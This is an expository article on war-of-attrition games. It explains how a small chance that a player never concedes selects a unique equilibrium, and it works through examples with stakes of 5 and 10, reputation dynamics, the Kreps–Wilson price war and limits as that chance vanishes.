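# Wars of attrition with an uncompromising type: how a chance that the opponent never concedes affects equilibrium uniqueness

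## The war of attrition and why it has many equilibria

A war of attrition is a contest in which waiting harms both players and the first to quit gives the prize to the other. Examples include strikes and price wars between two firms in a market with room for only one. The idea comes from biology. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) asked how animals settle disputes without serious injury. In one of his cases, two birds try to set up territories in an area too small for both. They display at each other until one gives up and leaves for a site that is probably worse. Both birds, including the eventual winner, spend energy and lose breeding time during the display.

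The basic model of a war of attrition does not determine who concedes or when. It has a continuum of equilibria, ranging from immediate surrender by one side, through long fights, to immediate surrender by the other. Economists have therefore looked for small changes to the model that leave only one equilibrium. According to *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026), the most common change is to allow some chance that a player is a type that never concedes.

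### The game

The birds are players 1 and 2. Player i values the prize at v_i, and staying in the contest costs each player 1 per unit of time. If time is measured in days, v_1 = 5 means that the territory is worth five days of display to player 1. We can set the cost to 1 without loss of generality, because only the ratio of a player's prize value to that player's cost affects the choice. Both players know both values, an assumption called known stakes.

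Each player i picks a time t_i at which to quit if the other has not already quit, or picks infinity, which means never quitting. If t_1 is smaller than t_2, player 1 gets −t_1 and player 2 gets v_2 − t_1. Delay reduces both payoffs by t_1 because the contest ends when player 1 quits. If both quit at the same time, a coin toss decides the winner.

The war of attrition is equivalent to an auction in which each player's bid is their quitting time, the higher bidder wins, and both bidders pay the lower bid. Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, remark that "second-price all-pay auction" would be a better name for it. A player who never concedes has bid infinity. Because the winner's payment depends only on the loser's bid, this player pays nothing against an opponent who bids zero. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of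 Attrition*, traces the game's most extreme equilibria to the fact that a player can threaten to fight forever and pay nothing if the threat works.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of plans such that neither player could do better by changing only their own. A mixed strategy is a plan to choose at random, with set probabilities. Here it is a probability distribution over quitting times, and F_i(t) is the probability that player i has conceded by time t. Player i's concession rate, λ_i, is the hazard rate of conceding, meaning the probability per unit of time that player i concedes, given that they have not conceded yet.

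When players are unsure about each other, each may be one of several types, and only the player knows which. Opponents learn about a player's type by Bayesian updating, which means that after seeing what the player did, they shift their belief towards the types that were more likely to do it. When the stakes are known, each player has only one type, so an opponent who is still waiting on the third day has revealed nothing.

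### The concession rates

In one kind of equilibrium, player 1 quits at once and player 2 plans to wait for at least v_1. Player 1 cannot gain by staying, since outlasting player 2 would cost at least as much as the prize is worth, and player 2 already wins at no cost. The same works with the roles reversed. In equilibrium, the players cannot both choose definite quitting times and fight until the earlier one, because the player who chose the earlier time is certain to lose and would save the cost of the fight by quitting at the start. The contest can therefore last only if the players randomise.

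A player will randomise only over quitting times that have the same expected payoff, and this requirement is enough to pin down the concession rates. Suppose player 1 has lasted until some moment and compares quitting now with waiting a further short time dt. Waiting costs dt. During that time player 2 concedes with probability λ_2 dt, and the concession is worth v_1. Player 1 is indifferent when

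dt = v_1 · λ_2 dt, so λ_2 = 1/v_1.

The same comparison for player 2 gives λ_1 = 1/v_2. Each player's concession rate depends on the *other* player's stake because, in equilibrium, that rate must keep the other player indifferent.

With a constant concession rate, the probability that player 2 is still in the contest at time t is e^(−t/v_1). Player 1 is then indifferent between whole plans as well as from one moment to the next. If player 1 plans to stay until t, the probability of winning is 1 − e^(−t/v_1), so the expected winnings are v_1(1 − e^(−t/v_1)). The expected waiting time is the integral of e^(−s/v_1) from 0 to t, which is also v_1(1 − e^(−t/v_1)). Subtracting the expected waiting time from the expected winnings leaves zero for any t, so every plan has an expected payoff of zero.

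Maynard Smith found this equilibrium for the case where both contestants value the prize equally, and he saw that an expected payoff of zero seemed absurd. If the prize were food, a population playing this way would use up all the energy it gained from contests in fighting them. He answered that v measures the winner's advantage over the loser. For the birds, v is the difference between breeding in the disputed territory and breeding in the next best place, so a contestant who breaks even does as well as one who went straight to the next best place.

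### The full set of equilibria

Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, worked out every equilibrium for a broad class of payoffs. In the game with constant costs, their answer reduces to the two rates above plus one loose end at the start. A player may have an initial concession, meaning a lump of probability F_i(0) with which that player concedes at the very start. At most one of the two can have one, and it can be of any size from 0 to 1. If the contest survives the first instant, both players concede at their constant rates for ever. In symbols,

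F_i(t) = 1 − (1 − F_i(0)) · e^(−λ_i t), with F_1(0) · F_2(0) = 0.

In equilibrium, at most one player concedes at time 0 with positive probability. If both did, either would do better by holding on for an instant, which would sacrifice almost nothing and give that player a real chance of winning the prize.

Next, suppose player 1 had a lump of probability later, say at exactly day 3. Player 2 would never quit just before day 3, because holding on a moment longer brings that chance of winning. But then player 1 would gain nothing by waiting through the stretch in which player 2 never quits, and would do better to quit before it began, so there can be no lump at day 3. Much the same reasoning excludes quiet periods after which conceding resumes, and without lumps or gaps only the steady rates remain. These results do not depend on treating time as continuous. Hendricks and colleagues report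 that when the contest has no final date, a version played in separate rounds has essentially the same family of equilibria.

Requiring subgame perfection, which means that each plan must be optimal at every later moment and not just at the outset, does not narrow the range of outcomes. Even the equilibria with immediate surrender survive. If player 1 should have left and has not, player 2 still has reason to wait, because player 2 can expect player 1 to leave at the next moment and loses almost nothing by staying until then. Alternatively, both can switch to the steady rates from then on, in which case player 1 still gains nothing by having stayed.

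### Why the lower-value player usually wins

An example in Levin's *Wars of Attrition* (2004) shows how odd some of these equilibria are. Let v_1 = 5 and v_2 = 10. The concession rates are λ_1 = 1/10 and λ_2 = 1/5, so player 2, who values the prize twice as much, concedes at twice the rate. If neither player concedes at the start with positive probability, player 1 wins with probability λ_2/(λ_1 + λ_2) = 2/3, and the contest lasts 1/(λ_1 + λ_2), or about 3.3 days, on average. Player 1's expected winnings are two thirds of 5 and player 2's are one third of 10. Both equal about 3.3, the amount each player expects to spend.

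An initial concession changes all of these figures except the rates:

| Initial concession | Chance that player 1 wins | Average length (days) | Expected payoff, player 1 | Expected payoff, player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, certain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Player 1, probability 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.7 | 0 | 5 |
| Player 1, probability 1/4 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Neither | 2/3 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2, probability 1/2 | 5/6 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 0 |
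| Player 2, certain | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In the row where neither player concedes at the start, the player with more at stake wins less often, though most people would expect that player to hold out longer. This happens because each player's concession rate must keep the other player indifferent between staying and conceding. As Wang (2022) explains in *N-Player War of Attrition with Complete Information*, a player whose cost of waiting is high relative to the prize will stay only if the opponent is conceding quickly, since only then is the chance of winning in the next moment high enough. If v_2 rises from 10 to 20, player 2 behaves exactly as before, but player 1 concedes at rate 1/20 instead of 1/10, and player 1's chance of winning rises from 2/3 to 4/5.

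In Wang's example, three firms are in a market that can support only two. The firms differ only in their fixed costs, and the most efficient firm has a 52 per cent chance of being the one to leave, compared with 14 per cent for the least efficient.

Several theorists have taken this as a reason to set the mixed equilibrium aside. Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson, in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, looked for a way to select the equilibrium in which the weaker player concedes immediately. Levin also suggests that it may be more realistic for player 1 to drop out at once. Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, calls the weaker player's better odds "an implausible prediction" and thinks it sensible to focus on the equilibrium without initial concession only when the players are alike.

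Equilibria with randomised quitting also face a more technical objection. In *The absence of attrition in a war of attrition under complete information*, Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022) let payoffs during the contest vary at random and gave the players different payoffs from leaving. They found that, however small the randomness and the difference, no equilibrium in which behaviour depends only on current conditions involves randomised quitting.

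These objections give more reason to reject the equilibria in the middle of the table than to choose between those in the first and last rows. The last row, in which the player with *more* at stake surrenders at once, is counterintuitive, but it satisfies the definition of Nash equilibrium as fully as the first. Gieczewski notes that even in the model of Georgiadis and colleagues, the equilibrium is unique only when the players' incentives to fight differ substantially.

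### The one free number

The two stakes and the initial concession determine everything in the table. Only the stakes are given, so varying the initial concession can produce any probability of winning from 0 to 1. The initial concession also determines who profits. If player 1 concedes at the start with probability F_1(0), player 2's expected payoff is F_1(0) · v_2 and player 1's is zero.

Watching long contests would not reveal the probability of initial concession, because after the first instant the concession rates are the same in every equilibrium that involves any fighting. Maynard Smith cites a study of Siamese fighting fish whose contests varied greatly in length and gave no consistent sign of which fish would win until close to the end. That fits constant concession rates well, whatever the probability of initial concession, provided it is less than one.

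Custom could determine which equilibrium is played. Maynard Smith considered contests in which each animal can see some label, such as which of them arrived first, that has no bearing on who would win a longer fight. The rule "the later arrival retreats at once" is then stable under natural selection, and so is the opposite rule. Whichever takes hold first persists. He also showed that the mixed strategy, which ignores the label, is no longer stable once a label is available. As an example, he described an experiment in which a male hamadryas baboon left a female to the male who had been with her first. When the experimenter swapped the two males' roles, their behavior reversed. But such a custom comes from outside the model, since the stakes and costs would be the same under the opposite custom.

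The gap arises because indifference determines how fast F_i rises but not where it starts. Each player's equation leaves one constant undetermined, and the rule against two initial concessions fixes only one of the two constants. A condition on how the contest ends could fix the other, but with known stakes there is none, because F_i(t) approaches 1 over time whatever its starting value. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) showed in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* that private stakes do not generally remove the problem. A player who might never concede does supply the missing condition, because F_i can then no longer approach 1.

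## Two players with known stakes, either of whom may never concede

The two birds have the same stakes as before and the same cost of 1 per day, but now either of them may never leave. With probability z_i, player i is an uncompromising type, who never concedes. Otherwise player i is a rational type, who concedes only when the expected payoff from conceding is at least as high as that from waiting, and may do either when the two are equal. The players' types are independent. Both players know z_1 and z_2, but each player's type is known only to that player.

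Levin describes the uncompromising type as a player whose cost of continuing is negative. A bird of this type enjoys displaying, so it never has a reason to stop. It could also be following a fixed rule or be too stubborn to leave. The reason doesn't affect the analysis, because the opponent cares only about the chance of a concession.

If z_1 and z_2 are both above zero, the game has exactly one equilibrium. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) gives the fullest proof, for a version in which two people bargain over a pie, and almost all of it also applies to the birds. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020), a survey of that bargaining literature, states the result for Nash equilibrium, so uniqueness does not depend on subgame perfection or any other extra requirement.

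### How a reputation grows

F_i(t) is the probability that player i has conceded by time t, averaged over both types. The uncompromising type never concedes, so F_i(t) cannot exceed 1 − z_i.

Imagine 100 possible versions of player 1, of which 5 are uncompromising, so that z_1 = 0.05. If 60 of them would have conceded by day 3, then 40 would still be there, including all 5 uncompromising ones. A player 2 who sees player 1 still displaying on day 3 therefore raises the probability that player 1 is uncompromising from 5 per cent to 5/40, or 12.5 per cent. In general this belief, player i's reputation, is

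z_i / (1 − F_i(t)).

It can only rise while player i stays. When it reaches 1, every rational version of player i would have left already.

### Why there is only one equilibrium

The proof begins by ruling out pauses. Suppose player 1 never concedes between day 3 and day 5 but might concede later. Player 2 would not concede between those days either, because conceding just after day 3 would save the cost of waiting. We can take this shared pause to be as long as possible, so that conceding resumes on day 5 or right after it.

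As at time 0 in the basic game, the players cannot both have a lump of probability on day 5, so suppose player 2 has none. Player 1 would then rather concede just after day 3 than on day 5 or very soon after, because waiting the extra two days brings almost no chance of winning. But if player 1 won't concede on day 5 or very soon after, player 2 has no reason to either, and the pause lasts longer than we supposed. This contradiction shows that both players keep conceding with some probability in every interval until conceding stops for good.

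Neither player can have a lump after time 0, because the opponent would pause just before it, and pauses are ruled out. No time comes before 0, so one player can still have a lump there.

Without pauses or lumps in concession, a rational player must be willing to concede at every moment until concessions stop. This is the same indifference condition as in the basic game, so it gives the same concession rates, λ_1 = 1/v_2 and λ_2 = 1/v_1. The uncompromising types don't change these rates because player 2's decision depends only on the overall probability that player 1 concedes in the next moment. But the rational type must concede faster and faster to keep the overall rate constant. If player i's reputation is 0.8, the player is rational with probability 0.2, so the rational type must concede at five times the rate λ_i.

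The difference from the basic game comes at the end. The formula for F_i(t) is still

F_i(t) = 1 − (1 − F_i(0)) · e^(−λ_i t),

but F_i(t) now has a ceiling of 1 − z_i, and it reaches that ceiling on a definite date. With no initial concession, the date is the exhaustion time

T_i = −ln(z_i)/λ_i.

An initial concession brings forward the date by which all rational types have conceded. Concessions cannot stop before that date, because a rational player who knew that the opponent would never concede would gain nothing by waiting and would quit.

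Both players' rational types must also have all quit by the same moment, and no earlier for one player than for the other. Suppose player 1's rational types had all quit by day 12, while player 2 might still be rational. On day 12 a rational player 2 would be certain that player 1 will never concede, and would quit at once, so player 2 would quit that day with positive probability. But then a rational player 1 who was about to quit late on day 11 would wait a little longer for the chance to win the prize, so player 1's rational types would not all have quit by day 12.

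Call the shared moment T*. At most one player makes an initial concession, so the other takes the whole of their exhaustion time to run out. The player who does make one runs out sooner than they otherwise would. It follows that

T* = min(T_1, T_2),

and that the player with the larger T_i must make the initial concession. Its size has to bring that player's reputation to exactly 1 at T*:

z_i · e^(λ_i T*) / (1 − F_i(0)) = 1, so F_i(0) = 1 − z_i · e^(λ_i T*).

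For the player with the smaller exhaustion time, the same formula gives zero. If player j is that player, substituting T* = −ln(z_j)/λ_j gives a form without T*, which Pei (2023), in *Lecture 7*, uses as well:

F_i(0) = 1 − z_i · z_j^(−λ_i/λ_j).

The stakes and the two starting probabilities now fix everything, including the initial concession that the basic game left free.

These plans form an equilibrium. After the first instant, all quitting times up to T* give a rational player the same expected payoff, and staying beyond T* lowers it. The player who may concede at the start expects zero from quitting either then or later, and so is willing to randomise. The other player would do worse by quitting at the start than by waiting an instant, because waiting brings a real chance of winning with almost no loss from the delay.

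Fanning and Wolitzky describe the result as a race to a reputation of 1. The player with the larger exhaustion time would otherwise lose the race, but the initial concession gives that player's reputation a "head start". When a player who might well have conceded at the start does not, the opponent considers that player more likely to be uncompromising than before.

### What fails when both players are certainly rational

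When z_1 = z_2 = 0, much of the proof still works. There are still no pauses or lumps after time 0, and the concession rates are the same in a contest that survives the first instant. But the rational types no longer run out in finite time. The ceiling on F_i(t) is now 1, which F_i(t) approaches but never reaches, so both exhaustion times are infinite. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* proves for a broader class of games that, unless one player is certain to concede at the start, there is no date before the horizon by which the contest is certain to end.

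If both players' probabilities of never conceding are zero, there is no date by which they finish conceding, so the requirement that they finish together places no limit on the initial concession. In the formula, z_i · e^(λ_i T*) becomes zero times infinity, which has no definite value.

The basic game has equilibria in which player 1 surrenders immediately. If player 1 fails to surrender, player 2 can treat this as a slip and fight on. Certain surrender by a rational player 1 is no longer an equilibrium once player 1 may be uncompromising. If every rational player 1 surrendered at time 0, a player 1 who stayed would have to be uncompromising, and a rational player 2 would leave at once. A rational player 1 would then do better to stay for that extra instant.

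### The example with stakes of 5 and 10

Let v_1 = 5 and v_2 = 10, as before, so that λ_1 = 0.1 and λ_2 = 0.2, and let each player be uncompromising with probability 0.05. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, the exhaustion times are

T_1 = 3.0/0.1 ≈ 29.96 days and T_2 = 3.0/0.2 ≈ 14.98 days.

Player 2 would win the race by a wide margin, because player 2 concedes at twice player 1's rate. The more likely a rational player 2 is to have quit by a given day, the more strongly player 2's staying suggests that player 2 will never concede. The fast concession rate that made player 2 look weak in the basic game is therefore an advantage here.

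Player 1 therefore makes the initial concession, with probability

F_1(0) = 1 − 0.05 · e^(0.1 × 14.98) ≈ 0.776.

This probability averages over both types of player 1, so a rational player 1 quits at once with probability 0.776/0.95, or about 0.82. If player 1 does not quit at once, its reputation jumps from 0.05 to 0.224, while player 2's stays at 0.05. From then on player 1's reputation grows at 10 per cent a day and player 2's at 20 per cent, compounded continuously, and both reach 1 just before the end of day 15.

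Now raise z_1 to 0.3 and leave everything else alone. T_1 falls to 12.04 days, which is less than T_2, so player 2 makes the initial concession:

F_2(0) = 1 − 0.05 · e^(0.2 × 12.04) ≈ 0.444.

Player 1 now has the advantage despite having half as much at stake, because player 2 has good reason to fear that player 1 will never concede. Until one player concedes, the two cases develop as follows.

| Time | Player 1's reputation, z_1 = 0.05 | Player 2's reputation, z_1 = 0.05 | Player 1's reputation, z_1 = 0.3 | Player 2's reputation, z_1 = 0.3 |
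|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.050 |
| Just after the start | 0.224 | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.090 |
| Day 5 | 0.369 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.245 |
| Day 10 | 0.608 | 0.369 | 0.815 | 0.665 |
| Day 12.04 | 0.745 | 0.556 | 1 | 1 |
| Day 14.98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When z_1 = 0.05, a rational player 2's concession rate rises from about 0.21 per day at the start to about 1.1 per day on day 14, although the overall rate stays at 0.2 per day.

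If both players are uncompromising, the contest never ends. With z_1 = z_2 = 0.05, this happens with probability 1/400. It doesn't affect the rational players' expected payoffs, since any rational player has conceded by T*.

Player 2 wins about 85 per cent of the time when z_1 = 0.05, compared with a third of the time in the basic game's equilibrium without initial concession. Nearly all of that improvement comes from concessions at the first instant. Player 1 still wins about two thirds of the contests that continue past it, which is the pattern that Levin and others found implausible. That pattern matters less with uncompromising types because 78 per cent of contests end at the first instant.

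### When only one player may be uncompromising

If player 2 is certainly rational and player 1 is uncompromising with any probability z_1 above zero, player 2 concedes immediately with certainty, whatever the stakes.

This follows from the formula, since z_2 = 0 gives F_2(0) = 1 − 0 = 1. A rational player 2 must concede by the finite date T_1, and when z_2 = 0, player 2 is certainly rational. But conceding at a constant rate always leaves some probability that player 2 is still in the contest at T_1, and the proof has already ruled out a lump of concession at that date to remove the rest. Player 2 must therefore concede at the very start.

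We can also work backwards. If the two fought, player 1's reputation would eventually reach 1 and player 2 would quit. Knowing this, a rational player 1 would not concede shortly before that date. Player 2 would then have nothing to wait for during that last stretch and would quit before it began. Repeating the argument from each new, earlier date leaves no time at which player 2 would be willing to fight. Abreu and Gul credit Roger Myerson's 1991 game theory textbook with the bargaining version of this result.

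For a fixed z_1, the probability that player 2 concedes at the start rises gradually to 1 as z_2 falls to zero. With stakes of 5 and 10 and z_1 at 0.05, player 2 concedes at the start with probability 1 − 400 · z_2 whenever z_2 is below 0.05², or 0.0025. This probability is 0.6 when z_2 is 0.001, 0.96 when z_2 is 0.0001, and 1 when z_2 is zero.

Player 2 knows that player 1 may be uncompromising, while player 1 has no such doubt about player 2. Because of this asymmetry, player 1 gets the whole prize, worth 5, without paying anything, even when player 1 is rational rather than uncompromising.

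### The effect of stakes, costs and starting probabilities

Player 1 wins the race if T_1 is less than T_2. Putting in the concession rates and rearranging, this happens when

v_1 / ln(1/z_1) > v_2 / ln(1/z_2).

Each side of the inequality depends on only one player, so we can read it as that player's strength. Strength increases with the player's stake and with the starting probability that the player is uncompromising. It is proportional to the stake but depends on the starting probability only through its logarithm. If player 2's stake is twice player 1's, player 1 needs a z_1 equal to the square root of z_2 to be equally strong. When z_2 = 0.05, z_1 must be 0.224, more than four times as high.

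The table shows how the outcome depends on the starting probabilities when the stakes are 5 and 10. The expected payoffs are for the rational types and follow from the initial concession, as in the basic game.

| z_1 | z_2 | T_1 (days) | T_2 (days) | Initial concession | Chance that player 1 wins | Expected payoff, player 1 | Expected payoff, player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 30.0 | 15.0 | Player 1, 0.776 | 0.15 | 0 | 7.8 |
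| 0.10 | 0.05 | 23.0 | 15.0 | Player 1, 0.553 | 0.29 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 0.224 | 0.05 | 15.0 | 15.0 | Neither | 0.66 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 12.0 | 15.0 | Player 2, 0.444 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 30.0 | 34.5 | Player 2, 0.600 | 0.87 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 30.0 | Infinite | Player 2, certain | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Raising z_1 from 0.05 to 0.224 reduces player 2's expected gain to zero, while a rational player 1's expected gain stays at zero. Above 0.224, player 1's expected gain becomes positive and player 2's remains zero. Abreu and Gul point out the same feature in their bargaining game, where a small change in one player's patience changes the expected payoff of only one of the two.

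The third row also shows that a unique equilibrium can be bad for both players. When they are equally strong, neither makes an initial concession, and both rational types expect zero, the same as if they had walked away, because the fight uses up everything they could have expected to win. This happens whenever the two players have identical stakes and identical starting probabilities.

Raising one player's stake now lowers the other's chance of winning, as most people would expect. With z_1 = z_2 = 0.05 again, raising v_2 from 10 to 20 increases player 1's probability of conceding at the start from 0.776 to 0.894 and cuts player 1's chance of winning from 15 per cent to 8 per cent. In the basic game's equilibrium without initial concession, the same change increased player 1's chance of winning from 2/3 to 4/5. Player 1 still wins a larger share of the contests that continue past the first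 instant, but fewer contests do.

Costs need no separate treatment because v_i is the value of the prize divided by the cost of waiting. If player 2's daily cost doubles, v_2 falls from 10 to 5. The players are then equally strong, and player 1's initial concession disappears. If both players' costs double instead, the concession rates double and the exhaustion times halve, but the initial concession stays the same.

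Levin allows for both what a player spends per day until the contest ends and the interest lost by delaying the payoff the player could have had by conceding. Dividing the prize by their sum gives the v_i to use, and the rest of the analysis is unchanged. Bargaining models in the style of Abreu and Gul include only the lost interest.

If the stakes are 5 and 10 and each player has the same starting probability z of being the type that never concedes, the weaker player concedes immediately with probability 1 − √z. This probability approaches 1 as z shrinks toward 0, which gives the immediate surrender that Kornhauser and colleagues wanted to select.

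### Where the idea comes from

The requirement that both reputations reach 1 together goes back to *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), which addresses the chain-store paradox, Reinhard Selten's puzzle about predatory pricing. A monopolist faces a possible entrant in each of a fixed number of rounds. If the entrant comes in, the monopolist either gives way or fights, and fighting costs both firms money. In the last round there are no later entrants to deter, so the monopolist gives way. Fighting in the round before would therefore achieve nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This is a paradox because fighting early seems a sensible way to deter later entrants.

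Kreps and Wilson added a small chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting. This one-sided doubt nearly ends entry. In their example, with a chance of one in a thousand, an entrant stays out as long as more than ten rounds remain.

Kreps and Wilson then supposed that a single entrant plays every round and might also be tough, meaning that it gains from entry even when the monopolist fights. The result is a price war in which each firm tries to outlast the other. They drew this game on a square, with the probability that the monopolist is tough along one side and the probability that the entrant is tough along the other. A curve joins the corner where both probabilities are 0 to the corner where both are 1.

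Unless the starting probabilities lie on the curve, one firm gives in at the start with positive probability. If it does not, the other firm's belief that it is tough jumps, which puts the pair of beliefs on the curve. Both beliefs then rise along the curve until one firm gives in or both beliefs reach 1. On two edges of the square, one firm is known not to be tough, and the one-sided analysis applies.

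The birds' reputations follow a curve of the same kind. After the first instant, player i's reputation at time t is e^(−λ_i (T* − t)), so player 1's reputation raised to the power v_2 equals player 2's raised to the power v_1. With stakes of 5 and 10, player 1's reputation is the square root of player 2's, as in every row after the start in the table of reputations. Starting probabilities of 0.05 and 0.05 put player 1's reputation too low for the curve, and 0.3 and 0.05 put player 2's too low. In each case, the player whose reputation is too low concedes with some probability at the start, and not conceding raises that player's reputation to the curve.

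Kreps and Wilson's price war has a fixed final date, so the value of winning shrinks as time passes and the firms concede at increasing rates. No rational firm fights until the final date. Suppose only the entrant might concede at the very start, the monopolist is tough with probability 1/10, and the entrant loses as much per day when the monopolist fights as it earns when the monopolist gives way. If both firms are still fighting when a tenth of the time remains, each is then certain that the other is tough.

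The price war also depends on both firms having a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson considered a series of entrants who are all of the same type but play only one round each. The first entrant has little to gain from pretending to be tough, and if it is not tough it nearly always stays out.

Abreu and Gul credit Kreps and Wilson with both the uniqueness of equilibrium and simultaneous exhaustion. The credit for uniqueness is generous, because the uniqueness theorem in the 1982 paper covers only the game in which the monopolist alone may be tough, and it assumes that fighting never makes the monopolist look less tough. For the price war, Kreps and Wilson assumed the general form of the equilibrium and then solved for its details. They called this derivation heuristic and said they had not checked every step of the link between their continuous-time version and the game played in rounds.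 Their analysis clearly does include simultaneous exhaustion, since they chose the one curve that passes through the corner where both beliefs are 1. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson later observed that without the tough types, the continuous-time price war has a whole family of equilibria in which both firms fight.

Kreps and Wilson worried that their own method could produce almost any outcome if a theorist chose the small doubt cleverly enough, and they thought game theory offered no help in choosing it.

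## What happens as the chance of an uncompromising opponent shrinks to zero

Kreps and Wilson's worry would carry less weight if every sufficiently small doubt led to the same outcome. To test this, theorists let the chance of an uncompromising type shrink towards zero and find what the unique equilibrium approaches, which is called the vanishing limit. Adding such types is a perturbation, a small change made to a game to see which equilibria survive it. When the chance is exactly zero, the game is the basic one again, with its continuum of equilibria. The vanishing limit is one of these equilibria, so taking it is a way of choosing among them.

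### When the stakes differ

If the stakes remain 5 and 10 and each player is uncompromising with probability z, player 1 concedes at the start with probability 1 − √z.

| z | Last day on which anyone concedes, T* | Player 1's initial concession | Player 1's reputation just after the start | Average length of contests that end (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.0 | 0.776 | 0.224 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 23.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
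| 0.0001 | 46.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.000001 | 69.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

As z falls, the longest possible contest gets longer, but the average contest gets shorter. The maximum length increases because reputations start lower and grow no faster than before, since concession rates depend only on the stakes.

The longer race also forces player 1 to surrender. Player 2's reputation grows at 20 per cent a day and player 1's at 10 per cent, so in the time player 2's reputation takes to climb from z to 1, player 1's would climb only from z to √z. When z is 0.0001, player 1's reputation would reach only 0.01, which is too low by a factor of 100. To make up that factor at the start, player 1 must concede immediately with probability 0.99.

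Even if player 1 is always ten times as likely as player 2 to be uncompromising, player 1 almost certainly concedes at the start once both probabilities are small enough. At z_1 = 0.1 and z_2 = 0.01, the two are equally strong, and neither concedes at the start. At z_1 = 0.001 and z_2 = 0.0001, player 1 concedes at the start with probability 0.90, and at 0.00001 and 0.000001, with probability 0.99. Fanning and Wolitzky's general result for bargaining is that if the ratio of the two probabilities stays within fixed bounds as both go to zero, the player with the lower concession rate concedes at the start with a probability that approaches 1. The other player's reputation grows exponentially faster, which over a long enough time outweighs any fixed advantage in the starting probabilities.

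As z shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches immediate surrender by player 1, but immediate surrender is not itself an equilibrium for any z above zero. A rational player 1 still stays with some probability, which falls from about 9 per cent when z is 0.01 to about 1 per cent when z is 0.0001.

The limit also determines what happens if player 1 stays. In the basic game, player 1's surrender can rest on player 2's threat to wait forever, but here it does not. If player 1 stays, player 1's reputation is √z, which also goes to zero, so player 2 still thinks player 1 is almost certainly rational. Both players then concede at their steady rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per day.

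### Players with equal or nearly equal stakes

If both stakes are 10 and each player initially has probability z of being uncompromising, neither player concedes at the start, for any z. As z goes to zero, the equilibrium therefore approaches the basic game's equilibrium without initial concession, in which the contest lasts five days on average. Identical players also behave identically in the limit when stakes are private, which is why *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) uses this limit.

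When the stakes are equal, both players' reputations grow at the same rate, so a fixed ratio between the starting probabilities has the same effect even as both probabilities shrink to zero. If player 1 is twice as likely as player 2 to be uncompromising, player 2 concedes at the start half the time.

Shinsuke Kambe found that delay in bargaining disappears as the chance of irrationality goes to zero, while Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel found that it persists. Abreu and Gul reconcile these results by showing that the case Compte and Jehiel assumed, in which the two sides are alike, is special. When the two sides' probabilities of irrationality shrink at the same rate, delay disappears for almost all other combinations of patience and possible demands.

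Exact equality may be rare, but near-equality has much the same effect unless z is extraordinarily small. With a common z and v_1 below v_2, player 1's initial concession is

F_1(0) = 1 − z^(1 − v_1/v_2).

For stakes of 9 and 10 the exponent is only 0.1, so Player 1 concedes at the start with probability 0.37 when z is 0.01 and 0.60 when z is 0.0001. The probability reaches 0.99 only when z falls to 10^(−20). At z = 0.01 the contests still last about three days on average, compared with 4.7 in the basic game's equilibrium without initial concession. The limit is a good guide when the players are very unequal but a poor one when they are similar. Myatt reports a similar sensitivity when the stakes are private.

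### Irrational strategies that sometimes concede

*Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"* was the first study of wars of attrition to let the chance of an uncompromising opponent go to zero. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, say its model has a single irrational type on each side and lets the probabilities of those types go to zero in order to select one equilibrium.

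Kornhauser and colleagues add one specific "irrational" strategy for each player to the game. In each period, the irrational type waits with a set probability and otherwise concedes, whatever the opponent does. If that probability is 1, the type never concedes. Depending on which irrational strategies the theorist chooses, the method may leave a single equilibrium, in which the weaker player concedes immediately.

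In their abstract, a player is weaker if they are more impatient, or if their irrational strategy is to wait in any period with the higher probability. The bird example agrees about impatience, which raises the cost of waiting relative to the prize and so lowers v_i. But the reputation race between the birds gives the opposite ranking for the probability of waiting.

Suppose that an irrational player 2 leaves at a rate of 0.12 per day, while an irrational player 1 still never leaves. Player 2's overall concession rate must remain 0.2 to keep player 1 indifferent, but staying is now weaker evidence of irrationality because irrational players 2 also leave. The belief that player 2 is irrational therefore grows at 0.2 − 0.12, or 8 per cent a day, compared with 10 per cent for player 1. If each player is irrational with the same initial probability z, player 2 would take longer to be believed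 irrational with certainty, and so concedes at the start with probability 1 − z^0.2. As z shrinks to zero, this probability approaches one, even though player 2 has twice as much at stake.

Whichever ranking is right for the original model, the strategies assumed for the irrational types can override the effect of the stakes on who surrenders. To predict that the player with less at stake surrenders, a theorist has to assume something about how the irrational types behave, as well as that they are rare.

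### Probabilities that shrink at different speeds

Restricting attention to types that never concede does not make the limit unique either. For stakes of 5 and 10, the formulas for the initial concessions are

F_1(0) = 1 − z_1/√z_2 and F_2(0) = 1 − z_2/z_1²,

with a negative value counting as zero. Both depend only on how z_1 compares with the square root of z_2. Let z_2 = ε and z_1 = A·√ε, where A is a fixed positive number, and let ε go to zero. If A is below 1, player 1's initial concession is 1 − A. If A is above 1, player 2's is 1 − 1/A². In both cases ε cancels out, so the initial concession is the same for every small ε and in the limit.

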